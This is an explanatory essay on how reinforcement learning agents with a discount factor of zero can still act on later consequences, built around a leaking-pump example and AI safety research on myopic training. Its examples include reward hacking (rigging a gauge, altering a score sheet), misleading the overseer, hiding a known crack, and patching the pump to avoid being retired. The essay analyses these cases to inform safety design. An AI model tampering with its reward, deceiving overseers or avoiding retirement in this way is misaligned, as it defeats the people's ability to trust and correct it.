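# Foresight without a stake in the future: how agents with a discount factor of zero can take account of later consequences

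## The puzzle of foresight in an agent that gives the future no weight

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight future rewards get. An agent with a discount factor of zero chooses whatever brings the most reward in the present step and gives no weight to later rewards. Researchers often call such agents "myopic". The simplest of them ignore the later consequences of their actions, but researchers in AI safety and decision theory have described several arrangements under which such an agent acts on those consequences, in some cases much as a long-range planner would. This matters in practice because some safety researchers would like AI systems that do useful long-term work without having a stake in how the future turns out.

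### Steps, rewards and the discount factor

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The action also helps determine the next state. An episode is a series of steps that training treats as one self-contained run, such as a game of chess.

How much an agent can do in one step depends on the design. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of the same name, defines a step as ending when the agent gets a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to. One step may therefore be a single chess move or an entire computer program, and an agent that cares only about the present step can still plan a good deal within it.

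An agent that looks beyond the present step needs some way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is the discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Suppose the rewards are 3 now, 4 at the next step and 8 at the step after that. With γ = 1 the sum is 15. With γ = 0.5 it is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. With γ = 0 it is 3, because every term after the first is zero.

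Later rewards are usually uncertain, and they depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the agent has to work with expectations. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted rewards that the agent can expect to follow from it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

In this formula, s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. V(s′) is the discounted sum of rewards from s′ onwards, and E is the average over the possible next states. At γ = 0 the second term drops out and the action value is just the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with a horizon of one step.

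An agent that gives the future no weight sometimes loses nothing by ignoring it. For example, a program might pick an advertisement for each of a stream of unrelated visitors, already knowing how often people click on each advertisement. Its choice for one visitor has no effect on the next, so maximising each reward separately also maximises the sum. When present actions affect later states, however, maximising each reward separately can reduce the sum.

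### Two opposite meanings of a zero discount

The phrase "discount rate of zero" has opposite meanings in different fields. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), a much-cited post on the safety of agents that give the future no weight, describes them as having "a time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0. Some reinforcement learning textbooks also use "discount rate" for γ itself. In economics, a discount rate of zero means that future outcomes count as much as present ones.

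In economics, a discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value with each year of delay. A rate of ρ per year corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of zero gives a factor of 1 and the future counts in full. No finite rate gives a factor of exactly zero. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the standard framework, which multiplies the well-being at each time by a factor for that time, and notes that this factor could be 1 at every time. *A formula for success* (2020), a review of British practice by the consultancy Oxera, makes the same point about the rate of pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that concerns delay alone. When that rate is zero, people alive now and people alive later get equal weight. The British government was then using a pure time preference rate of 0.5%.

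A table from the Mercatus Center, an American policy research centre, shows how the discount rate affects the present value of saving 10,000 lives a hundred years from now. The present value is 10,000 lives at a rate of 0%, 520 at 3%, and 12 at 7%. An agent with a discount factor of zero would give saving those lives no present value.

From here on, a "zero-discount agent" is one with γ = 0, meaning that its own utility gives weight 1 to the present step and weight 0 to every later one. Xu and Hubinger use "utility" for whatever the agent is internally trying to maximise, which can differ from the reward it receives in training. Training on immediate reward alone therefore does not guarantee a zero-discount agent.

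### A leaking pump

Suppose an agent looks after a leaking water pump. It can patch the leak, which brings a reward of 5 in this step and 0 in the next, when the patch fails. Or it can repair the pump properly, which brings a reward of only 2 in this step, because the pump is out of service for most of that time, but 10 in the next, when the pump runs well.

The repair is better over the two steps, and any agent with a discount factor above 0.3 will choose it. A plain zero-discount agent compares only the immediate rewards, 5 and 2, and chooses the patch. It would do so even if the repair gave a reward of 10,000 at the next step. If both jobs gave a reward of 5 today, it would be indifferent between them, because later rewards have zero weight and cannot break the tie.

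The case for building an agent that gives the future no weight comes from AI safety. Many of the behaviours that safety researchers fear most involve accepting a loss now for a later gain. Xu and Hubinger, for example, describe deception as one way of sacrificing reward now for reward later. A system whose aims differ from those of its developers might behave as they wish during training, even where this sets back its own aims, so that it can pursue them once nobody is correcting it. An agent that gives later reward no weight seems to have no motive for such a plan.

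Farquhar and colleagues apply similar reasoning to what they call multi-step reward hacking, an unwanted strategy that earns high reward over several steps, at least two of which are necessary together and insufficient alone. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of the paper's main contributors, gave the example of an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. In the pump example, the agent could spend a whole step, for a reward of 0, rigging the pressure gauge so that every later patch registers as a perfect repair. A patient agent might find this well worthwhile, but a zero-discount agent would count only the loss of the 5 that a patch would have earned in that step.

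Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only if somebody notices the bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues recall the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only afterwards. This did no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward captures only part of what people want, experts may be unable to tell whether a strategy they cannot follow is brilliant or exploits a gap in the reward. Removing the motive for long schemes does not depend on anyone detecting them.

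Even with this protection, an agent may seek high approval by bad means within a single step, as Lindner told AXRP. If rigging the gauge took only a moment and raised today's reading, an agent with a discount factor of zero would have an incentive to do it.

Repairing the pump and slowly rigging the gauge both give up reward now for more reward later, so setting γ to zero removes the motive for both. Anyone who wants the repair without the rigging has to reintroduce foresight in a way that favours only the repair.

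### Seeing the future and valuing it

The patching agent need not be ignorant. "Short-sighted" can mean that an agent predicts later events badly, or that it predicts them well and gives them no weight. In what follows, an agent *sees* a later effect if its model of the world predicts that effect, and *values* it if the effect enters its utility with a weight above zero. The two vary independently:

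| | Values later steps | Gives later steps no weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees later steps clearly** | Predicts the 10 that follows a repair, and repairs in order to get it | Predicts the 10 just as well, and patches |
| **Sees later steps dimly** | Would want the 10, but has a poor estimate of it and may patch | Patches, with little idea of what will follow |

The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied agents that value later steps and see them dimly, in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). Their agents are perfectly patient. To judge a later payoff, such an agent runs a noisy mental simulation of it and combines the result with a prior expectation, that is, with what it would have guessed beforehand. The noisier the simulation, the more the agent leans on the prior. If the prior guess is zero, the uncertainty follows the usual bell curve and the variance of the noise grows in proportion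 to the delay t, then the estimate comes out on average as the true payoff multiplied by

1 / (1 + kt)

where k is the variance of the noise at a delay of one step divided by the variance of the prior. This has the shape of a discount function (a hyperbolic one, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out), although the agent does not discount at all. It shades its estimates because it does not trust them.

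With k = 3, this agent would, on average, treat the pump's later reward of 10 as if it were 2.5. The repair then looks worth 4.5, against 5 for the patch, so the agent patches. An observer who saw only that choice could not tell it from a zero-discount agent, but the two respond differently to better information. If a clearer simulation brings k down to 1, the later reward counts as 5, the repair looks worth 7, and the patient agent chooses the repair. The zero-discount agent would still patch, even with a perfect forecast.

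Farquhar and colleagues have the second kind of agent in mind, one that foresees later consequences but is indifferent to them. They write that an agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack but not "choose" to, because at that moment it does not "care" about the returns from a future action (the quotation marks are theirs).

### Why foresight seems idle, and how it might not be

The puzzle is what such an agent could do with its knowledge of the future. People ordinarily use foresight to find means to ends, and a means has value because of what it leads to. Philosophers call this value instrumental, a form of extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates it with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. If each thing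 is good because of the next, the chain must end in something that is good in its own right and that accounts for the goodness of everything before it. Philosophers call the value of that last thing intrinsic.

The encyclopedia is about what is really good rather than what an agent's utility function rewards, but the same structure applies to both. A repair is worth doing because it leads to a sound pump, and a sound pump is worth having because it brings a reward of 10 at the next step. A zero-discount agent gives that reward no weight, so the reward gives it no reason to value the sound pump or the repair. Even if the agent predicts the sound pump in perfect detail, the prediction will make no difference to what it does.

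This argument wrongly assumes that the chain of reasons must run forward in time and stop at the later reward. The chain can also pass through tomorrow and end today, if something the agent values today is connected with what happens tomorrow. This connection does not have to be causal in the ordinary direction. A later effect can matter to a zero-discount agent only if something that counts in the present step depends on that effect, on a forecast of it, or on a choice correlated with the agent's own. Otherwise, the two actions differ only in outcomes to which the agent gives zero weight, and foresight cannot affect its choice.

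The literature contains five main ways of supplying the connection. Applied to the pump, they look like this:

- The immediate reward can contain a forecast, so that the agent collects today a sum reflecting how well the pump is likely to run tomorrow.
- An overseer who looks ahead can approve of the repair at the moment the agent chooses it, and the agent then repairs for the sake of the approval.
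- An agent whose present reward depends on acting as a skilled engineer would act will repair the pump, because the engineer, who does think about tomorrow, would repair it.
- Successive time steps can cooperate, if the agent reasons that earlier decision-makers much like itself will have chosen as it now chooses, so that repairing goes together with having inherited a pump in good order.
- If the agent can sell the pump at the end of the step, a buyer who expects it to run well will pay more for it today.

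In all five cases, γ stays at zero and the agent's motive lies entirely within the present step. The agent is therefore only as far-sighted as whatever connects that step to later consequences. Suppose the pump's owner wrongly believes that a coat of paint will keep it running and rewards the agent on that belief. An agent with a discount factor of zero will paint the pump even if it knows better, because its reward today depends on the owner's forecast and not on the pump's eventual breakdown.

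## How an immediate reward can contain the value of later outcomes

The most direct way to make a zero-discount agent act on later consequences is to pay it now for what its action is likely to lead to. If the payment equals the optimal action value, the agent behaves exactly as a far-sighted one would. The optimal action value, Q*, is what an action is worth if the agent chooses as well as possible from then on:

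Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A far-sighted agent does best by taking the action with the highest Q*. If a zero-discount agent receives Q* as its immediate reward, the two agents compare the same numbers and, apart from ties, make the same choice in every state.

Patching the leaking pump brings a reward of 5 now and nothing later, so its action value is 5. Repairing it brings 2 now and 10 at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 its action value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If an agent with a discount factor of zero receives these action values as immediate rewards, it will repair the pump.

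The 0.9 here is part of the score and reflects how much the score's designer cares about the next step. The agent's discount factor is still 0. If the agent also discounted by 0.9, it would count the future twice, and the repair would total 20, its score of 11 plus 0.9 × 10 for the sound pump. Double counting does no harm in the pump example, because patching still totals 5 and the agent would still choose the repair.

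In other environments, double counting is disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an "instrumental goal", which gives a reward of −1 for each step spent there, and then a "terminal goal", which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state for a long time. The best policy is to pass straight through the instrumental goal. But if the reward includes even a small part of each state's long-run value, the instrumental goal can become rewarding in itself. An agent that maximises its average reward then stays there permanently and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

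For example, suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 20, the way back takes 100 steps, and the distorted reward for the instrumental goal is 1. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal receives 1 per step, while one that continues to the terminal goal and returns receives 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.2 per step.

A zero-discount agent would avoid this trap if its reward were the full value of the next state. That value already includes later outcomes, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. The instrumental goal is valuable only because the terminal goal comes after it, so moving on always earns a higher reward than staying.

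### From any score back to a reward

The conversion also works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be an approval function, a score that an action receives when the agent takes it, before anyone sees the consequences. Whatever scores M contains, it is the optimal action value of this reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

To check this, suppose a far-sighted agent receives R and values its later options at M. The value of an action is then R plus γ times the best M in the next state. This second term cancels the one subtracted in R, which leaves M(s, a). If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, no other set of action values satisfies the equation.

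In the pump example, the best score available at the next step is 10 after a repair and 0 after a patch. The formula therefore gives the original rewards, 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2 for repairing and 5 − 0 = 5 for patching.

The reward the formula produces need not be sensible. Suppose the owner who believes in painting the pump gives painting a score of 12, and the painted pump then breaks down, so that the best score at the next step is 0. The formula assigns painting a reward of 12, so the zero-discount agent that paints for approval behaves like a far-sighted agent for which painting is worth 12 in itself. Even if M were a table of random numbers, an agent that followed it would be optimal for some reward. We therefore cannot conclude from the equivalence alone that approval-seeking agents will share the typical habits of far-sighted ones, such as gathering resources. Whether they do depends on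 how M assigns its scores.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) proved a closely related result in *IQ-Learn*. Their agents choose actions at random, favouring those with higher values, and gain some value from varying their choices. They showed that, for any fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), each reward function corresponds to exactly one function of this "soft" action value, and vice versa. Using this correspondence, their program learns only action values from expert demonstrations, then calculates the rewards from those values. On standard benchmarks, these rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

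However, behaviour alone does not determine which reward an agent is maximising. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the method cannot identify a unique reward without a further convention. For example, adding 100 to both of the pump's first-step scores changes the recovered rewards to 102 and 105 but leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

The reverse conversion also needs a reward that can depend on the action. Suppose two ways of repairing the pump lead to the same next state, but the owner scores one at 11 and the other at 8 because in the second the agent did not ask permission. A reward that depends only on states would give both repairs the same action value, so it could not reproduce M. An approval function that depends on how the agent acts, as well as on the result, may therefore have no equivalent reward based only on outcomes.

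### Reward shaping and an adjustable horizon

The idea of putting foresight into the reward is older than the debate about safety. Reinforcement learning researchers often add bonuses to the reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Careless bonuses can change what the agent learns to do. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It uses a potential Φ, which is a number attached to each state, and pays the agent for changes in it:

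F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, these added rewards cancel out because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions cannot change that potential.

One natural potential is V*, the value of a state to an agent that chooses optimally from there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 1999 paper called this choice particularly desirable, and shows that the shaped reward is then the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The pump is worth 11 before the job, 10 after a repair and 0 after a patch. The shaped reward for repairing is 2 + 9 − 11 = 0, and for patching it is 5 + 0 − 11 = −6.

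The gap between the two is still 6, but the best action in every state now scores 0. An agent that looks ahead has nothing more to gain, so it makes the same choices at any discount factor. Using advantages therefore avoids the double counting that raw action values can cause.

The 1999 guarantee holds even if the potential is badly wrong, but only when the agent discounts by the same γ as the bonus. Suppose the pump's owner wrongly gives a patched pump a potential of 10 and a repaired one a potential of 5. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both actions, the reward is now 5 + 9 = 14 for patching and 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 for repairing. An agent with γ = 0.9 still repairs, because it expects the patched pump's inflated potential to be subtracted at the next step. A zero-discount agent ignores that subtraction and patches. Setting the γ in the bonus to 0 as well would not help,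 because the bonus would become −Φ(s), which is the same for every action and so cannot reflect their later consequences.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of the action values. For a patient learner, the potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. Because a zero-discount agent cannot make this correction, its foresight is only as accurate as the potential.

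Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned the division of labour between reward and agent into an adjustable setting. Their method takes a heuristic h, a prior guess at the value of each state, and a number λ between 0 and 1. It changes both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ · E[h(s′)]

new discount factor = λγ

At λ = 1 the agent faces the original long-range problem. At λ = 0 it has a discount factor of zero, and all its foresight comes from h. The table applies this to the pump and shows the total value of repairing it, first with a correct forecast that the repaired pump will be worth 10, then with a mistaken forecast of 2. Patching is worth 5 in every case.

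| λ | Agent's discount factor | Value of repairing, forecast 10 | Value of repairing, forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 + 0 = 11 | 3.8 + 0 = 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 6.5 + 4.5 = 11 | 2.9 + 4.5 = 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 9 = 11 |

λ does not affect the agent's choice when the forecast is correct. With the mistaken forecast, the agent with a discount factor of zero patches, while an agent that does half of the looking ahead itself still repairs.

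A heuristic can be useful without being accurate. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every state's heuristic value changes nothing. They also tested two heuristics on a row of ten states, one using the states' values under random behaviour and the other using their values under a short-sighted policy. Random behaviour earned less from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend as the true ones and worked better as a heuristic. With that heuristic, the agent found the best policy even with λ at 0.5 or below.

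They also tested the method on simulated robots, using heuristics designed by hand or fitted to recorded runs. The agents generally learned faster than with standard methods, although the gain was small on one task and the method may have settled on a worse solution on another. These results support using a shorter horizon but provide little evidence about a horizon of one step, because the method raises λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience, and on a hopping robot the best setting stayed close to 0.95.

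### Foresight in human feedback

People who rate a single action may already be considering its later consequences. If so, their ratings are closer to action values than to rewards, and an agent can use them without looking ahead.

An early experiment suggested that a human trainer's immediate reward can contain the value of later outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone had 42 people train an agent online to cross a small grid to a goal, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Each agent had one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. Agents with a discount factor of 0 did best, and success fell steadily as the factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. They also tested models of the feedback that 19 earlier trainers had given on another task, driving a simulated car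 out of a valley. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance.

They attribute this to people giving more praise than blame. If walking in a circle brings slightly more praise than punishment, an agent that adds up all future reward will circle forever, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise. Of the 42 online trainers, 35 gave feedback that made the net reward positive for at least one such circuit. In later work, Knox and Stone changed similar tasks so that they continued after the goal, and agents with higher discount factors then learned successfully. The 2012 result is good evidence against adding up human praise as if it were ordinary reward, but weaker evidence that trainers consider later consequences each time they press a key.

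Knox and colleagues make a more direct case for foresight, arguing that people compare two stretches of behaviour by regret, meaning how far each departs from the best available choices. The standard way of learning from human preferences assumes instead that people compare the reward collected within each stretch. In one of their examples, two short paths through a grid each have a reward of −2 so far, but one is on the best route to the goal and the other has a regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

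If people judge by regret, a program that tries to learn their reward function learns the optimal advantage instead. Knox and colleagues use this to explain an oddity in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers used to fine-tune ChatGPT and other language models on people's preferences between responses. In the systems they discuss, training treated each reply in a conversation as a separate problem, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. They call this decision unexplained, since a conversation has many turns. If the learned score is an advantage, however, the decision does no harm, because the score already accounts for the reply's effect on later turns.

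The evidence that people judge by regret comes from an earlier study by members of the same group, in which regret fitted a set of human preferences better than collected reward did. The 2023 experiments used artificial preferences generated from regret, so they show what would follow if people judged this way. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared agents that took the action with the highest learned score with agents that treated the score as a reward to add up over time. Small errors in the learned scores could bias the second kind of agent toward seeking or avoiding the end of the task. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the direction of this bias correctly predicted which did better.

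Marklund and colleagues are more critical of adding up such scores. They give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that infers that she enjoys vegetables more will keep cooking them, when healthier ice cream would have served her better. They prove that, if people judge a step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, a standard method trained on enough comparisons between single steps will learn the value function and treat it as the reward. In their three-state environment, optimising this learned reward over the long run leads to the worst outcome.

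### How errors in the forecast add up

Real scores are never exactly right. Suppose M is within ε of the optimal action value for every action in every state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that an agent that always takes the action with the highest M loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best possible discounted sum. The γ here is again the one in the score. By its own standard, a zero-discount agent loses nothing.

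M can be at most ε too high for the action the agent takes and at most ε too low for the best action, so the agent gives up at most 2ε at each step. Adding up these losses over all steps, with discounting, gives the bound 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

With the pump, the two action values are 6 apart, so errors below 3 in each value cannot change the choice. Small errors can accumulate more over a long task. The bound is 20ε at γ = 0.9, 200ε at γ = 0.99 and 2,000ε at γ = 0.999.

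The total at stake also grows with the horizon, and the loss per step is still only about 2ε, but a longer horizon makes it harder to keep ε small. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, action values can reach 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A forecast with an error of 1% of that maximum has an ε of 0.1 in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one. The possible loss is then up to 2 out of 10 in the shorter task. In the longer one, the bound is 200, which exceeds the total at stake and so guarantees nothing. To keep the same guarantee over a horizon ten times as long, the forecast's error has to be one tenth as large relative to the maximum value.

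This is the worst case. An error that changes the score of every action in a state by the same amount doesn't affect the choice. The forecaster only needs to get the difference between the available actions right, though that difference may be tiny compared with everything that will happen afterwards.

Singh and Yee also caution that an agent can fail completely even when its numerical loss is small. If its only objective is to reach a distant goal, discounting may make reaching that goal worth barely more than never reaching it. They add that the bound does not guarantee that training will produce accurate values, and that nobody can calculate ε directly without already knowing the optimal values.

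### What the equivalence assumes

M must therefore be correct for a zero-discount agent to match a far-sighted one exactly. In practice, M has to come from a person, a learned model or some other overseer.

The match also requires that the agent cannot influence how M is computed. The formulas above treat M as a fixed table of scores, but an overseer bases each score on what the agent shows them. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method rewards each step with an overseer's forecast. They prove that their agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, meaning it could not raise its utility by setting them directly. It does have such an incentive over the approval it receives in the present step. If a misleading remark to the pump's owner would raise the score for patching from 5 to 12, a zero-discount agent would get the most reward by making the remark and patching the pump.

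## Whether taking account of the future differs from valuing it

If the owner scores the pump jobs accurately, an agent with a discount factor of zero repairs the pump, and so does an agent that wants it to run well tomorrow. A sceptic may doubt that the two really differ. Economists often treat a utility function as only a summary of an agent's choices. On that view, two agents that always choose alike have the same preferences, and nobody could test the claim that only one of them values tomorrow.

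Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, raised a version of this worry in 2019. Any goal about the state of the world can be turned into a goal about the agent's outputs by scoring each possible output on how well it would serve the original goal on average. An agent that maximises this score does exactly what the original goal recommends. In the pump example, "get the most out of the pump over two steps" becomes "11 points for repairing, 5 for patching", which doesn't mention tomorrow.

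Demski was replying to Evan Hubinger, who later co-wrote *Open Problems with Myopia* with Mark Xu. Hubinger had distinguished between objectives about the world, the agent's own experience, and the agent's output. An agent with an objective about the world easily acquires reasons to influence many things. One with an objective about its experience might gather resources to simulate itself having that experience. Hubinger therefore wanted agents with objectives about their output. Demski assumed that these objectives would have to be simple, to exclude converted goals like the one above. Hubinger answered that simplicity was the wrong measure, and that the objective should depend on the output directly, not through the output's consequences.

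This answer works because Demski's conversion holds only while the scores stay up to date. Suppose the agent learns that the repair will fail. If it wants the pump's rewards, it lowers the value of repairing from 11 to 2, but if it follows a fixed list of scores, repairing still scores 11. An agent that keeps revising the list from its own forecasts has an objective that depends on consequences, so it in effect values the future. Two agents can therefore have identical scores today and still differ in what would change those scores.

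Even an agent that seeks only today's approval falls slightly short of Hubinger's standard, because the owner's reaction is a consequence of what the agent does, although it comes within the present step. Another participant in the discussion noted a similar problem with an agent that cares about the physical record of its output in a computer's memory. Such an agent has a goal about the world, so the objective has to concern the output as the program's code defines it.

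### One player per time step

Demski also proposed a general way to write down which rewards an agent cares about at which time. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that the agent's nth decision gives to the ith reward. For a zero-discount agent, the weights are

fₙ(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise.

For an agent that discounts exponentially, which is the usual kind in reinforcement learning, they are

fₙ(i) = γ^(i − n) for i ≥ n.

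The table shows the weights that the first two decisions give to the first three rewards. The second decision cannot affect the first reward, so that entry is blank.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 0.9, decision 1** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| **γ = 0.9, decision 2** | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| **γ = 0, decision 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **γ = 0, decision 2** | – | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent counts reward 3 as 0.9 times as important as reward 2 in both decisions. It judges every trade-off still open at the second step as it did at the first, so it has no reason to abandon its earlier plan. This property is called dynamic consistency, or time consistency. Demski defines it as the weights being expressible as a function of i alone. Exponential weights meet this definition after rescaling, because multiplying all of decision n's weights by γⁿ gives γ^i without changing the agent's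 choices.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves the general rule that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights each later decision gives to the remaining rewards are a constant multiple of the weights the first decision gave them. A zero-discount agent fails this condition because its first decision gives reward 2 a weight of 0 and its second gives the same reward a weight of 1, which is not a multiple of 0.

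This inconsistency is unusual because the agent never reverses a plan. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 once the thirtieth day arrives. An agent with a discount factor of zero has no preference about the second step when it makes its first decision, so its second decision can't reverse an earlier preference.

Giving some weight to the near future can lead to worse results than giving it none. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent can stop at any time and collect a prize, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with γ = 0 takes 1/2 immediately. An agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything later, always prefers to wait one more step for a larger prize, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 stops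 at the third step. Farquhar and colleagues give another example, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it is inconsistent could treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each time step has its own player, who chooses only that step's action and judges the whole series of rewards by that step's weights. This can help the agent that waits forever, because if its first player knows that the second will stop, the first can safely wait and count on the 2/3.

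For a zero-discount agent, player n cares only about reward n. In the pump example, repairing would lower the first player's reward by 3 and raise the second player's by 10. The first player gains nothing from predicting what the second will do, because no later action can change a reward the first player has already collected. The separate players are only a device for analysis, and the agent may be a single program running throughout. Demski notes that the analysis also depends on the players not cooperating, since cooperation could lead them to act on a shared objective.

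Another limitation of the weights is that they specify which rewards count but not how the agent may influence them. Suppose the agent earns today's reward by correctly forecasting whether the owner will use the pump today, and the owner reads the forecast before deciding. Although the agent seeks only today's reward, it can get it by choosing a forecast that will cause the owner to act as predicted.

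In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski places agents that ignore later rewards in a wider group of agents that optimise through some channels of influence but not others. Another example is a predictor that changes its beliefs to match the world but doesn't try to make the world match its beliefs. Demski concedes that it might be odd to include short-sighted agents, because ignoring later rewards is "just a time-preference, nothing special". If so, a weight of zero on later rewards is as definite a preference as any other.

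### Desires held now and desires about later

The phrase "an agent that cares only about the present" could also describe an agent that acts only on its present desires, which might concern events many years away.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discussed a theory of this kind, the present-aim theory. In its simplest version, the Instrumental Theory, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. The Deliberative Theory replaces these with the desires they would have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The Critical Theory, which Parfit preferred, adds that some desires are irrational and that others may be rationally required.

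None of these versions limits what the desires can be about. Under the Instrumental Theory, a pump owner who now wants the pump to run next year has a reason to repair it today. The owner has this desire now, but it is about next year, so the owner does value what happens then.

Parfit contrasts the Instrumental Theory with the Egoism of the Present, the view that it is irrational to care about anything except one's own well-being at this moment. He imagines being in agony that will end for good in one minute. Pressing a button would stop the agony at once, but it would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If well-being consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, the Egoism of the Present implies that he should press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. The Instrumental Theory implies that he should not press it if his strongest present desire is to avoid the fifty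 years of agony.

An agent with a discount factor of zero resembles the egoist, with reward in place of pleasure. It would press the button if doing so raised its reward in the current step.

Parfit also observed that the two views may coincide if a person's interests consist in the fulfilment of any desires, including desires about distant events. Whatever best fulfils my present desires would then also be best for "me now". Counting desires about distant events in this way could also make a discount factor of zero meaningless. Suppose a designer sets γ = 0 but includes the actual condition of the pump next year in the first step's utility. The agent would then work to keep the pump sound, and would revise its plans whenever its forecast changed. It would value next year despite the zero in the formula. An agent gives later steps no weight only if its present utility does not depend on what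 actually happens in them, though it may depend on somebody's forecast of them.

An agent may know that it will badly want a sound pump tomorrow, and philosophers disagree about whether this knowledge gives it a reason to act today. Shemmer writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation, and that philosophers who base reasons on desires disagree about whether only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. The designer of a zero-discount agent has settled the question for that agent by giving tomorrow's desires no weight in its present utility.

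### Cases in which the agents choose differently

If taking account of the future differs from valuing it in more than name, agents that do only the first should sometimes choose differently from agents that do both. The first of three example agents has a discount factor of zero and maximizes the owner's approval score for the current step. The second maximizes the discounted sum of its approval scores over time, with γ = 0.9. The third maximizes the discounted sum of the pump's own rewards, also with γ = 0.9. In the ordinary case, the owner gives a score of 11 for a repair and 5 for a patch, and all three agents repair the pump. The following changes to this case make their choices differ.

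- **A doomed repair.** The agent knows that a hidden crack will make the repair fail by tomorrow, and the owner does not. The repair will bring a reward of 2 today and nothing afterwards.
- **A guaranteed score.** The agent can spend this step altering the owner's score sheet so that its next score will be 40 whatever it does. It does no work on the pump, and its score today is 0.
- **Retirement.** The owner will retire the agent if it repairs the pump, because a sound pump needs no attendant. If it patches the pump, it will stay on and get another job tomorrow, with a score of 10.

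| | Wants approval in this step | Adds up approval over time | Values the pump's rewards over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doomed repair** | Repairs (11 against 5) | Repairs (11 against 5) | Patches (5 against 2) |
| **Guaranteed score** | Repairs (11 against 0) | Alters the sheet (36 against 20) | Repairs (11 against 0) |
| **Retirement** | Repairs (11 against 5) | Patches (14 against 11) | Repairs (11 against 5) |

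In the first row, the approval-driven agent predicts the failure as accurately as the far-sighted agent does but still repairs the pump, just as it would paint the pump if the owner believed painting would help. This is the clearest sign that it takes account of the pump's future without valuing it. It also has no reason to mention the crack, because an owner who knew about it would give the repair only 2, and the most the agent could then earn is 5.

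In the second row, 36 is 0.9 × 40, and 20 is the 11 for repairing plus 0.9 × 10, where 10 is the best score available at the next step. Only the agent that adds up its scores will give up approval today for a better score tomorrow.

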